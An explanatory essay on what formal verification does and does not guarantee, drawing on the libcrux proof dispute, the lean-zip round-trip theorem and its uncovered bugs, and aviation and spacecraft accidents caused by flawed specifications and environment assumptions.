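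The code and the definition disagree, so nobody could have proved that they match, and an attempt would have exposed the error. The post is therefore mistaken in arguing that even a complete set of proofs would only have shown the code to match the wrong definition. According to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module unchecked, while its status page listed the module as verified. Two other errors escaped notice in a similar way. One was in the specification of encryption, which left out a conversion step and added numbers in two incompatible representations. The other was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095, fit in a single bit.

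The fourth error concerns the signature scheme ML-DSA. Kobeissi reports that some proofs used a wrong specification of multiplication as an axiom. This is worse than a skipped check, because a checker can accept false theorems if an axiom is false.

Cryspen had answered an earlier list of vulnerabilities on February 12, 2026, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Writing for the company, Bhargavan (2026) says that its guarantees cover only the verified modules and that libcrux is a young library with parts still unverified. The article attributes two recent bugs to unverified code and adds, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." It does not address the specification errors because Symbolic Software wrote its post later, in reply to that sentence.

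Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes, accused it of bad faith and later adopted the fixes under another name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and to be patient while Cryspen investigates. The two companies also disagree about whether every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which outsiders can check. Bhargavan writes that it must, but Symbolic Software reports that the build skips slow modules by default and that no automated run ever included them.

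Part of the argument is about the word "verified". If Symbolic Software's account of the build settings is right, the mistakes in ML-KEM's specification show that the status page was wrong. They do not show that a proved theorem was false, because a module that the checker skipped has no machine-checked proof. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed in how well they documented their proofs and ran them automatically.

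Code can be right even where its specification is wrong. Fonseca and colleagues argue that verification adds redundancy, because a verified component can fail only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains one that hides it. But programmers often write code to fit the specification, which makes matching mistakes more likely. Bhargavan describes an older library, HACL\*, with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and they had to change the code as well as the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that came with it.

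### What a round-trip theorem leaves open

In early 2026 a general-purpose AI, Claude, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved theorems about the result. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presents the main theorem about this program, lean-zip. For every compression level, and for any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB),

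decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The size limit is a side effect of how Claude built the proof. By June the theorem had a more flexible form, given in Lean (2026), in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the result holds for any data up to that size.

de Moura, Lean's chief architect, shows the theorem in a set of slides under the statement that the AI "proved the code correct". By itself, the theorem establishes much less. If both functions returned their input unchanged, it would hold and nothing would get smaller. If both reversed the order of the bytes, it would hold and no other program could read the files. It also leaves open what happens when lean-zip decompresses a file that some other program made, since the standard allows many encodings of the same data.

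No lossless compressor could meet a specification that required every output to be smaller than its input, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings. A specification could instead limit how much the output may grow, or require it to be no larger than the output of a simple reference method.

The format is easier to specify. If the decompressor provably accepted only valid files and decoded them as the standard requires, the round-trip theorem would show that the compressor writes valid files, because the decompressor accepts everything the compressor writes.

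Besides the main theorem, de Moura reports that Claude proved round trips for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, but these leave the same gap. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, also mentions proofs about Huffman codes and checksums, which are parts of the format. The round trips have machine-checked proofs, but for evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib, de Moura relies on zlib's test suite, which lean-zip passed. Neither account mentions a theorem about the size of the output.

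The blogger kirancodes had another Claude agent attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in lean-zip's code for unpacking ZIP archives, which had no specification. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents. Unlike the standard unzip program, lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made it crash.

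The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and belongs to the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and on a 64-bit machine the sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads as much of the file as it can into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it. This is the same kind of overflow as in binary search, and another 156-byte ZIP file triggered it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when kirancodes reported it and a fix was pending.

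## Aircraft software that met requirements that were wrong

No proof covered the software involved in four airliner accidents: a runway overrun at Warsaw in 1993, the sudden dive of a Qantas flight in 2008, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The manufacturers relied on testing, simulation, review and safety assessment, the lowest of the three grades of evidence. Airbus had written the flight-control requirements of the Qantas aircraft in a formal language, but doing so does not prove anything about them. Formal analysis went further with the collision-avoidance system TCAS II and its successor, ACAS X.

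In each accident, the software did what its designers had specified. They wanted its behavior to depend on facts such as whether the aircraft was on the ground or close to a stall, but a computer cannot measure these directly. The designers therefore used conditions on sensor readings instead, relying on the environment assumption that each condition would be true exactly when the corresponding fact was.

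| Aircraft | Fact that mattered | Condition in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, Warsaw | The aircraft is on the runway | Both main landing-gear struts are compressed, or the wheels on both sides are turning fast |
| Airbus A330, Qantas 72 | The nose is too high | A filtered average of two sensors is above a limit |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The nose is too high | One sensor is above a limit |

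### Lufthansa 2904

After landing, an airliner slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reverse thrust or fully raised spoilers can be disastrous in flight, so the A320 blocks both until it detects a landing. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

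The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the conditions for unlocking. Let L and R mean that the left and right main struts are compressed, and let v and w be the speeds of the left and right main wheels in knots. Then

spoilers allowed = (L and R) or (v > 72 and w > 72)

reverse thrust allowed = L and R.

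A strut compresses only under a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also required the wheels on both sides to be turning.

The control tower had reported a wind from the right, so the pilots banked slightly to the right to counter it. The right wheels therefore landed first:

| Time | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event | L and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
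| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch down | False |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches down | False |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust, without effect | False |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left strut compresses | True |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully open | True |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reverse thrust reaches its maximum | True |
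| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway | |

For nine seconds R was true and L was false. The alternative condition for the spoilers was also not met, because the left wheels were not yet on the runway. The right wheels were probably aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water), which kept them from spinning up. The pilots thought both sides had landed and tried the wheel brakes, which did not work either. They could not override the locks.

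Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that the aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes and that its wings still carried 49.5 tonnes at an airspeed of 149 knots, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts takes 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 for each, so even if the aircraft had landed with its wings level, the spoilers and reverse thrust would have unlocked only after about four seconds.

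A proof that the code implemented the two conditions would have succeeded. What failed was W, the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has both struts compressed or its wheels turning fast. (The opposite mistake, taking a signal from the landing legs for a touchdown while still in the air, probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.)

The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, and listed the braking logic among the things that had affected their actions. The recommended approach speed was 130 knots. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots if they expected windshear, a sudden change of wind, but the aircraft was flying at 159 knots at a height of 50 feet. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind, but the crew did not react to it or break off the landing. They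 had some excuse, because the tower's wind data were out of date and the manual did not explain how to calculate the extra runway needed at the higher speed. Three of the main tires were also badly worn.

Leyman calculated that the aircraft would have needed 3,160 m to stop. With logic like that of the A330, which accepts one main landing gear plus the nose gear, it would have needed 2,745 m, just short of the runway's end. Reducing the excess airspeed instead would have cut the distance to 2,700 m. Leyman concludes that singling out one cause is not useful. This seems right, but only the braking logic was a matter of specification. The commission recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override.

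### Qantas 72

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A330's flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high angle. On October 7, 2008, they pushed the nose down twice on a Qantas A330 that was cruising normally at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them when they hit the ceiling.

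The computers receive three readings of the angle, each through a separate data unit. For most measurements they use the middle one of three values, which protects against any single fault. They could not do this for the angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage and can both be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains the filter that Airbus used instead:

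1. Normally, the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average can change.
2. If either reading strays too far from the middle one of the three, the computers ignore both and keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stays wrong for more than one second, the computers reject its data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, the computers take one new average of the current readings, without comparing them or limiting the change.

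Step 4 is safe if a fault is brief, because the reading will have recovered by then. It is also safe if the fault lasts, because step 3 will have removed the faulty unit. But a spike shorter than a second may end before step 3 applies, and another spike may be under way when the 1.2 seconds run out. On the Qantas flight, one data unit was sending many such spikes, probably because it attached the label for one measurement to the value of another.

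Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 second | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |

The last value is the unchecked average, (50.6 + 2.3) / 2. The second spike lasted at least another 0.4 seconds. When it ended, the limit on the rate of change, intended to suppress false readings, made the computers return only gradually to the true angle. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

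Each computer had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. This guards against programming errors, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same gap. The channels disagreed after the dive began, but only because they had sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. Control then passed to other computers with the same filter, and less than three minutes later the aircraft dived again.

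Airbus introduced the gap while correcting another problem. It had originally planned to use the A320's filter, which had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this. Its engineers thought the aircraft could safely rely on an old value for at most 1.2 seconds during a maneuver, so they required a new value at that point.

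In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a dive that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The only cause it identified was two data units failing at once, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour, but a single unit was enough to cause the dive. The ATSB found no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours, which gives a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate was acceptable under the certification guidance for hazardous events but about 36 times Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹, though a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

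Airbus wrote the requirements in a formal language that gave every symbol an exact meaning. This made programmers less likely to misread the requirements and let Airbus generate simulation code from them automatically. It did not help with a case that the requirements handled wrongly. Airbus had assumed that no fault in a single data unit could defeat the filter, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had stated this assumption formally.

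The ATSB doubted that writing the assumption down would have helped, because Airbus had already considered the kinds of fault it knew about, and a broader requirement would not necessarily have led to more tests. It also thought that the automated safety tools of the time would probably have missed the problem, because they started from known types of failure. But it thought that engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically examining all types of input, especially where the filter switches modes. Model checkers are good at this kind of search. One that allowed a single data unit to send any sequence of readings could have found the two spikes without anyone having to imagine them first, but only if somebody had given it the unwritten requirement to check.

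### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack was too high while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

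Lion Air flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. On both flights, a faulty angle-of-attack reading had activated MCAS.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists the reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors that the Indonesian investigators identified. MCAS had no protection against a wrong reading from its sensor, whereas the A330's filter failed only for a particular pattern of spikes.

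MCAS had also become more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for high-speed maneuvers. It could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees, and only when a second signal showed high acceleration. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration condition. A wrong reading from one sensor could now move the stabilizer about four times as far as the original limit.

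The limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which cites The Seattle Times, investigators and Boeing tested repeated activations in a simulator in December 2018 and found that after two that the pilot had not counteracted, the control column was too heavy to move. Boeing had reasoned that pulling back on the column would be enough, but the crashes and later tests showed that pilots needed to use a pair of cut-out switches.

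Boeing's safety assessment depended on what the pilots would do. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transportation safety committee (KNKT), covers Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, how they would trim the aircraft and how heavy their workload would be. Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took about eight. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had not looked at repeated false activations.

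Pilots in a real emergency also had to work out what was wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" of the Ethiopian aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in the board's announcement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

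Boeing used these assumptions to class a false MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance from 1988, quoted by the ATSB, no single failure should have a catastrophic result. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the "major" classification.

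A proof that MCAS lowered the nose whenever its conditions held would not have prevented the aircraft's certification. A proof that the aircraft stayed controllable would have been more useful, but it would have required an assumption about how quickly pilots respond, and the obvious choice was the official figure of three seconds. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors before acting. It also now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never with more force than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the column.

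### TCAS II and ACAS X

TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision, depends just as much on how they react. It tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft equipped with it get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson's research group wrote a formal requirements specification of TCAS II for the FAA. The specification is a state machine, which lists the modes the system can be in and the conditions for moving between them. In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), Mats Heimdahl and Leveson used a program to check parts of version 6 for completeness and consistency. The specification is complete if, in every mode, at least one of the conditions for a move from that mode is true at any time, and consistent if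 no two of them are ever true together.

The rule "Climb if the other aircraft is below you, and descend if it is above you" is incomplete because it doesn't cover two aircraft at the same height. Changing the conditions to "at your height or below" and "at your height or above" covers that case but makes the rule inconsistent, because both instructions then apply. The program found real problems of both kinds in TCAS II, but it also raised false alarms because its ability to reason about arithmetic was limited. A rule that told pilots to climb toward the other aircraft could still pass the checks for completeness and consistency.

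On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried version 7 of the TCAS II collision avoidance system. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend, but an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The German investigators identified two immediate causes: air traffic control noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction.

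Version 7 could reverse its instructions if they were not working, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as they may when both descend together. The European air traffic organization Eurocontrol had proposed a correction before the accident. A simulation for the investigators indicated that the corrected logic would have instructed the Boeing's crew to climb, and that this would have prevented the collision if they had complied and the Tupolev had continued to descend. Version 7.1 included an improved form of the correction. Heimdahl and Leveson's results concerned an earlier version and did not address whether the instructions would keep aircraft apart, so none of this contradicts them.

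The developers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, replaced most of the hand-written rules with a large table of scores, which a computer calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions from which each instruction is safe, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. They proved the result with a theorem prover, then compared it with the table in a development version of ACAS X. In some situations, the table gave an instruction that their theorem did not show to be safe.

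This comes closer to the real requirement than a check for completeness and consistency, but the theorem still assumes that pilots follow the instruction within a stated delay. For a first instruction, the usual assumption is a five-second delay followed by acceleration at a quarter of g. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 12 seconds before they would meet, and one gets an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If its pilot waits five seconds, the aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, gaining 39 feet, and climbs another 97 feet in the remaining 3.9 seconds, for a total of 136 feet, which is enough. If the pilot takes eight seconds, as the Lion Air crew did, the aircraft gains only about 61 feet.

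## Spacecraft lost through reused assumptions and mismatched interfaces

Spacecraft software depends on assumptions about the vehicle it flies on and the numbers it receives from sensors and other programs. Between 1996 and 2016, mistakes in these assumptions destroyed a European rocket and two Mars missions, and probably a third. Nobody had formally verified the software in these four cases. Researchers did use a model checker on part of the experimental control program for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch, but another part of the program deadlocked in flight.

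### Ariane 5 and the horizontal bias

Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one number in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude (the direction it points in) and motion. The rocket carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design, particularly the software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

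Part of the software aligns the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which is north while the rocket stands still. It also calculates the horizontal bias, a value that indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed so quickly that the value passed this limit and the conversion failed.

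| Seconds from the start of ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and alignment continues for another 50 seconds |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit fails in the same way |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Alignment would have stopped |

Alignment serves no purpose after liftoff, but the routine kept running because of a requirement more than ten years old. Controllers of an earlier Ariane who halted the countdown in its last few seconds would normally have had to wait 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Keeping the routine running let them restart the countdown at once, which they did on one flight, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

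The designers had known that such conversions could fail. They examined every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk, but protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they judged each to be either physically limited or far below the maximum. This was true of the bias on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept it within the limit by an adequate margin. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the bias were proportional to that velocity, a peak of 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the limit, would become 40,000 on Ariane 5, which is over the limit.

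The rocket could have survived the failed conversion, but the unit's specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the standby unit is probably healthy, but a software fault affects both units. After the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the air tore the boosters from the rocket.

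The board points out that the supplier was following the specification when it made the unit stop at any exception. Verification could have helped only partly with the conversion, because proving that it never overflows requires an upper limit on the horizontal bias, which depends on the trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. If an engineer had used the limit from Ariane 4, the proof would have been valid but would not have applied to Ariane 5.

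The board said a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The project team had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

### The dispute over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". In the method they advocate, programmers write each routine's precondition and postcondition into the code, and these form the routine's contract. The programming language Eiffel can check contracts while a program runs. For the conversion that failed, they proposed this precondition:

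horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" says that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code. It argues that if the limit had been in the code, any competent review team would have checked that every call respected it, and that this would probably have prevented the crash.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that the proposed precondition would have missed the fault. It checks an integer, but the error occurred earlier, while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. It also sets no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which does not fit in 16 bits either. And the correct maximum depends on whether the routine scales the number first, so a programmer could set it incorrectly.

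Garlington's more important objection is that a correct precondition would not have been enough. A reviewer needed the trajectory to notice that Ariane 5 violated it, and the trajectory was not in the specification that the unit's supplier had. The main contractor had the trajectory but had helped decide to leave it out. Checking contracts during tests would not have helped unless the tests simulated an Ariane 5 flight, and such a test would have revealed the fault without a contract.

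Jézéquel and Meyer accepted that the project would probably have switched off the checks during the flight to save computing time. Leaving them on might not have saved the rocket, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

Jézéquel later wrote that the article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington supposed. In an online exchange with Meyer (Meyer and Gillon 2000), David Gillon raised an objection that is harder to answer. He pointed out that the project had reused the whole inertial unit, not a piece of its software. The calls to the conversion routine therefore came from code that had already flown on Ariane 4. A reviewer who checked them one by one would have found nothing new, because the change was in the rocket around the unit.

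The inquiry board's proposal keeps the best part of the contract idea. The board says the specification of every mission-critical device should declare any limits on use that result from how it was built, and that this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Flight planners are more likely to read a condition in a device's specification than one attached to a routine. The board also recommends including trajectory data in specifications, which answers Garlington's main objection.

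### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA already had a written condition of this kind for the data used to navigate its Mars Climate Orbiter. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also slightly changed the spacecraft's path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

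NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that a ground program had recorded the impulse from thruster firings in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software read a firing of 10 pound-seconds as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5. Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Unlike an earlier orbiter, this one had a lopsided solar array, and the pressure of sunlight on it kept speeding up the spacecraft's reaction wheels, which the thrusters had to fire to slow down.

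The spacecraft arrived on September 23, 1999. It could survive a closest approach of 80 km or more above the surface:

| Estimate of the closest approach | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Planned, at the last course correction | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated afterward with the right units | 57 km |

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter differs from the other failures because the specification was right and the program violated it. The program's developers and testers did not use the interface specification properly, and no one seems to have run an end-to-end test against it. According to a 1999 statement in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, "The problem here was not the error" but the failure to detect it.

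The navigators had several chances to catch the error. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so the navigators estimated the effect of each thruster firing themselves, using e-mails that told them when it happened. Within about a week of switching to the corrected files in April, they saw that something was wrong. But they measured the spacecraft's speed by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion toward or away from the Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. They discussed the discrepancy by e-mail but did not file a formal report. They learned only long after launch that the spacecraft's own software was calculating the velocity changes in the correct units and sending them to Earth.

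Verification was better suited to preventing this loss than any other described here. A tool that tracks units could have caught the error if applied to the program that wrote the file. A proof about the navigation software alone would have missed it, because the proof would have relied on the navigators' assumption that the incoming numbers were in newton-seconds.

### Mars Polar Lander

The orbiter's companion, the Mars Polar Lander, disappeared on December 3, 1999, as it was about to land. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut the engines down 40 meters above the ground.

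The sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, at a height of about 1,500 meters. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. It was not supposed to act on a recorded touchdown until the radar measured a height of 40 meters. At that height it also tested the sensors and would ignore any that still indicated contact.

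| Height | Sensor | Recorded touchdown | Sensor test | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m, as the legs unfold | Contact, for about 25 milliseconds | Yes | Not yet run | Not yet in use |
| Just above 40 m | No contact | Yes | Not yet run | On |
| 40 m | No contact | Yes | Passed | Off |

The brief signal had ended long before the test, so the sensor passed, but the software never erased the touchdown it had recorded. The lander was descending at about 13 meters per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at

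√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second,

instead of the planned 2.5. A single extra line, which resets the record before each new reading, corrected the program for a later lander.

A false signal lasting at least 20 milliseconds always caused the fault, and one lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds sometimes did. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a cold vacuum chamber. One leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines early in the first test, and two did in the second.

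The system requirements required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant, but not to use the data until the lander was near the ground. The software requirements omitted the second part, which should have prevented a false landing signal. They required the software to signal a landing after two consecutive positive readings from any good sensor, but did not specify when those readings had to occur. The software followed this rule and therefore accepted readings taken 1,500 meters up.

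Even the original sentence left out the fact that unfolding the legs could trigger the sensors. On June 16, 1997, the mechanical engineers had a test result that showed this. Two weeks later the programmers went through the touchdown code line by line with reviewers, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The programmers therefore had no reason to test for a false signal, nor would someone writing a formal specification from the same documents have had any reason to exclude one.

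The diagnosis is less certain than those for Ariane 5 and the Climate Orbiter because the lander sent no data during its descent. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, calls the evidence for an early shutdown "compelling" but says other causes cannot be ruled out.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) received data from its test lander Schiaparelli, which shut down its engines too early on October 19, 2016. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened normally at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. Shortly afterward, the instrument that measured the lander's rotation saturated, giving its maximum reading. According to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), this lasted about one second, longer than engineers expected.

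The navigation software used these readings to track the lander's attitude, so its estimate was now badly wrong. It needed the attitude to work out the lander's height from the radar, which measures distance along a slanting beam. It combined the correct radar distances with the incorrect attitude and calculated that the lander was below the ground.

The rule for stopping the thrusters depended on the estimated height and vertical speed. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the software compared the lander's potential energy, which is proportional to its height, with a positive threshold. The estimated height was negative, so the calculated energy was below the threshold and the condition for stopping was met at once. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters fired for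 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

An assumption about duration had failed here, as it had in the Airbus filter that accepted a second spike as a valid reading. Engineers had based their expectations on a computer model of the parachute opening, which the inquiry found unrealistic. With a better model, they might have anticipated the saturation. But BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought the lander could have survived the bad reading if it had used other checks. One obvious candidate is a requirement to reject a negative height while the radar still measures a distance of kilometers, which someone could write without knowing anything about parachutes.

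### Deep Space 1's Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was an artificial-intelligence program that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults with little help from the ground. It flew as an experiment on Deep Space 1. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues verified part of the program in 1997, two years before it took control of the probe.

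They worked on the Executive, the component that carries out plans by running many tasks at once. When a task needs a property to hold, such as a camera being on, it reserves that property in a lock table so that no other task can interfere. A background process called the daemon compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a reserved property stops holding, the daemon has to interrupt every task that depends on it.

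The researchers rewrote the part of the Executive that handled the lock table, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model. They gave this to SPIN, a model checker, which explored every order in which the tasks in the model could take their steps. They specified two properties:

- a task releases all its locks before it ends;
- if a reserved property fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

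Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and SPIN then ran each check in at most 20 seconds. The work uncovered five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program repeat some work. The programmers said testing would probably not have found them.

One of the five was in the daemon, which sleeps when it has nothing to do. To avoid missing anything, it looks at a counter of recent events before going to sleep:

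1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no problem.
2. It looks at the counter, sees no new events, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it does so, a property fails. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without having noticed the failure.

The researchers suggested making steps 2 and 4 a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

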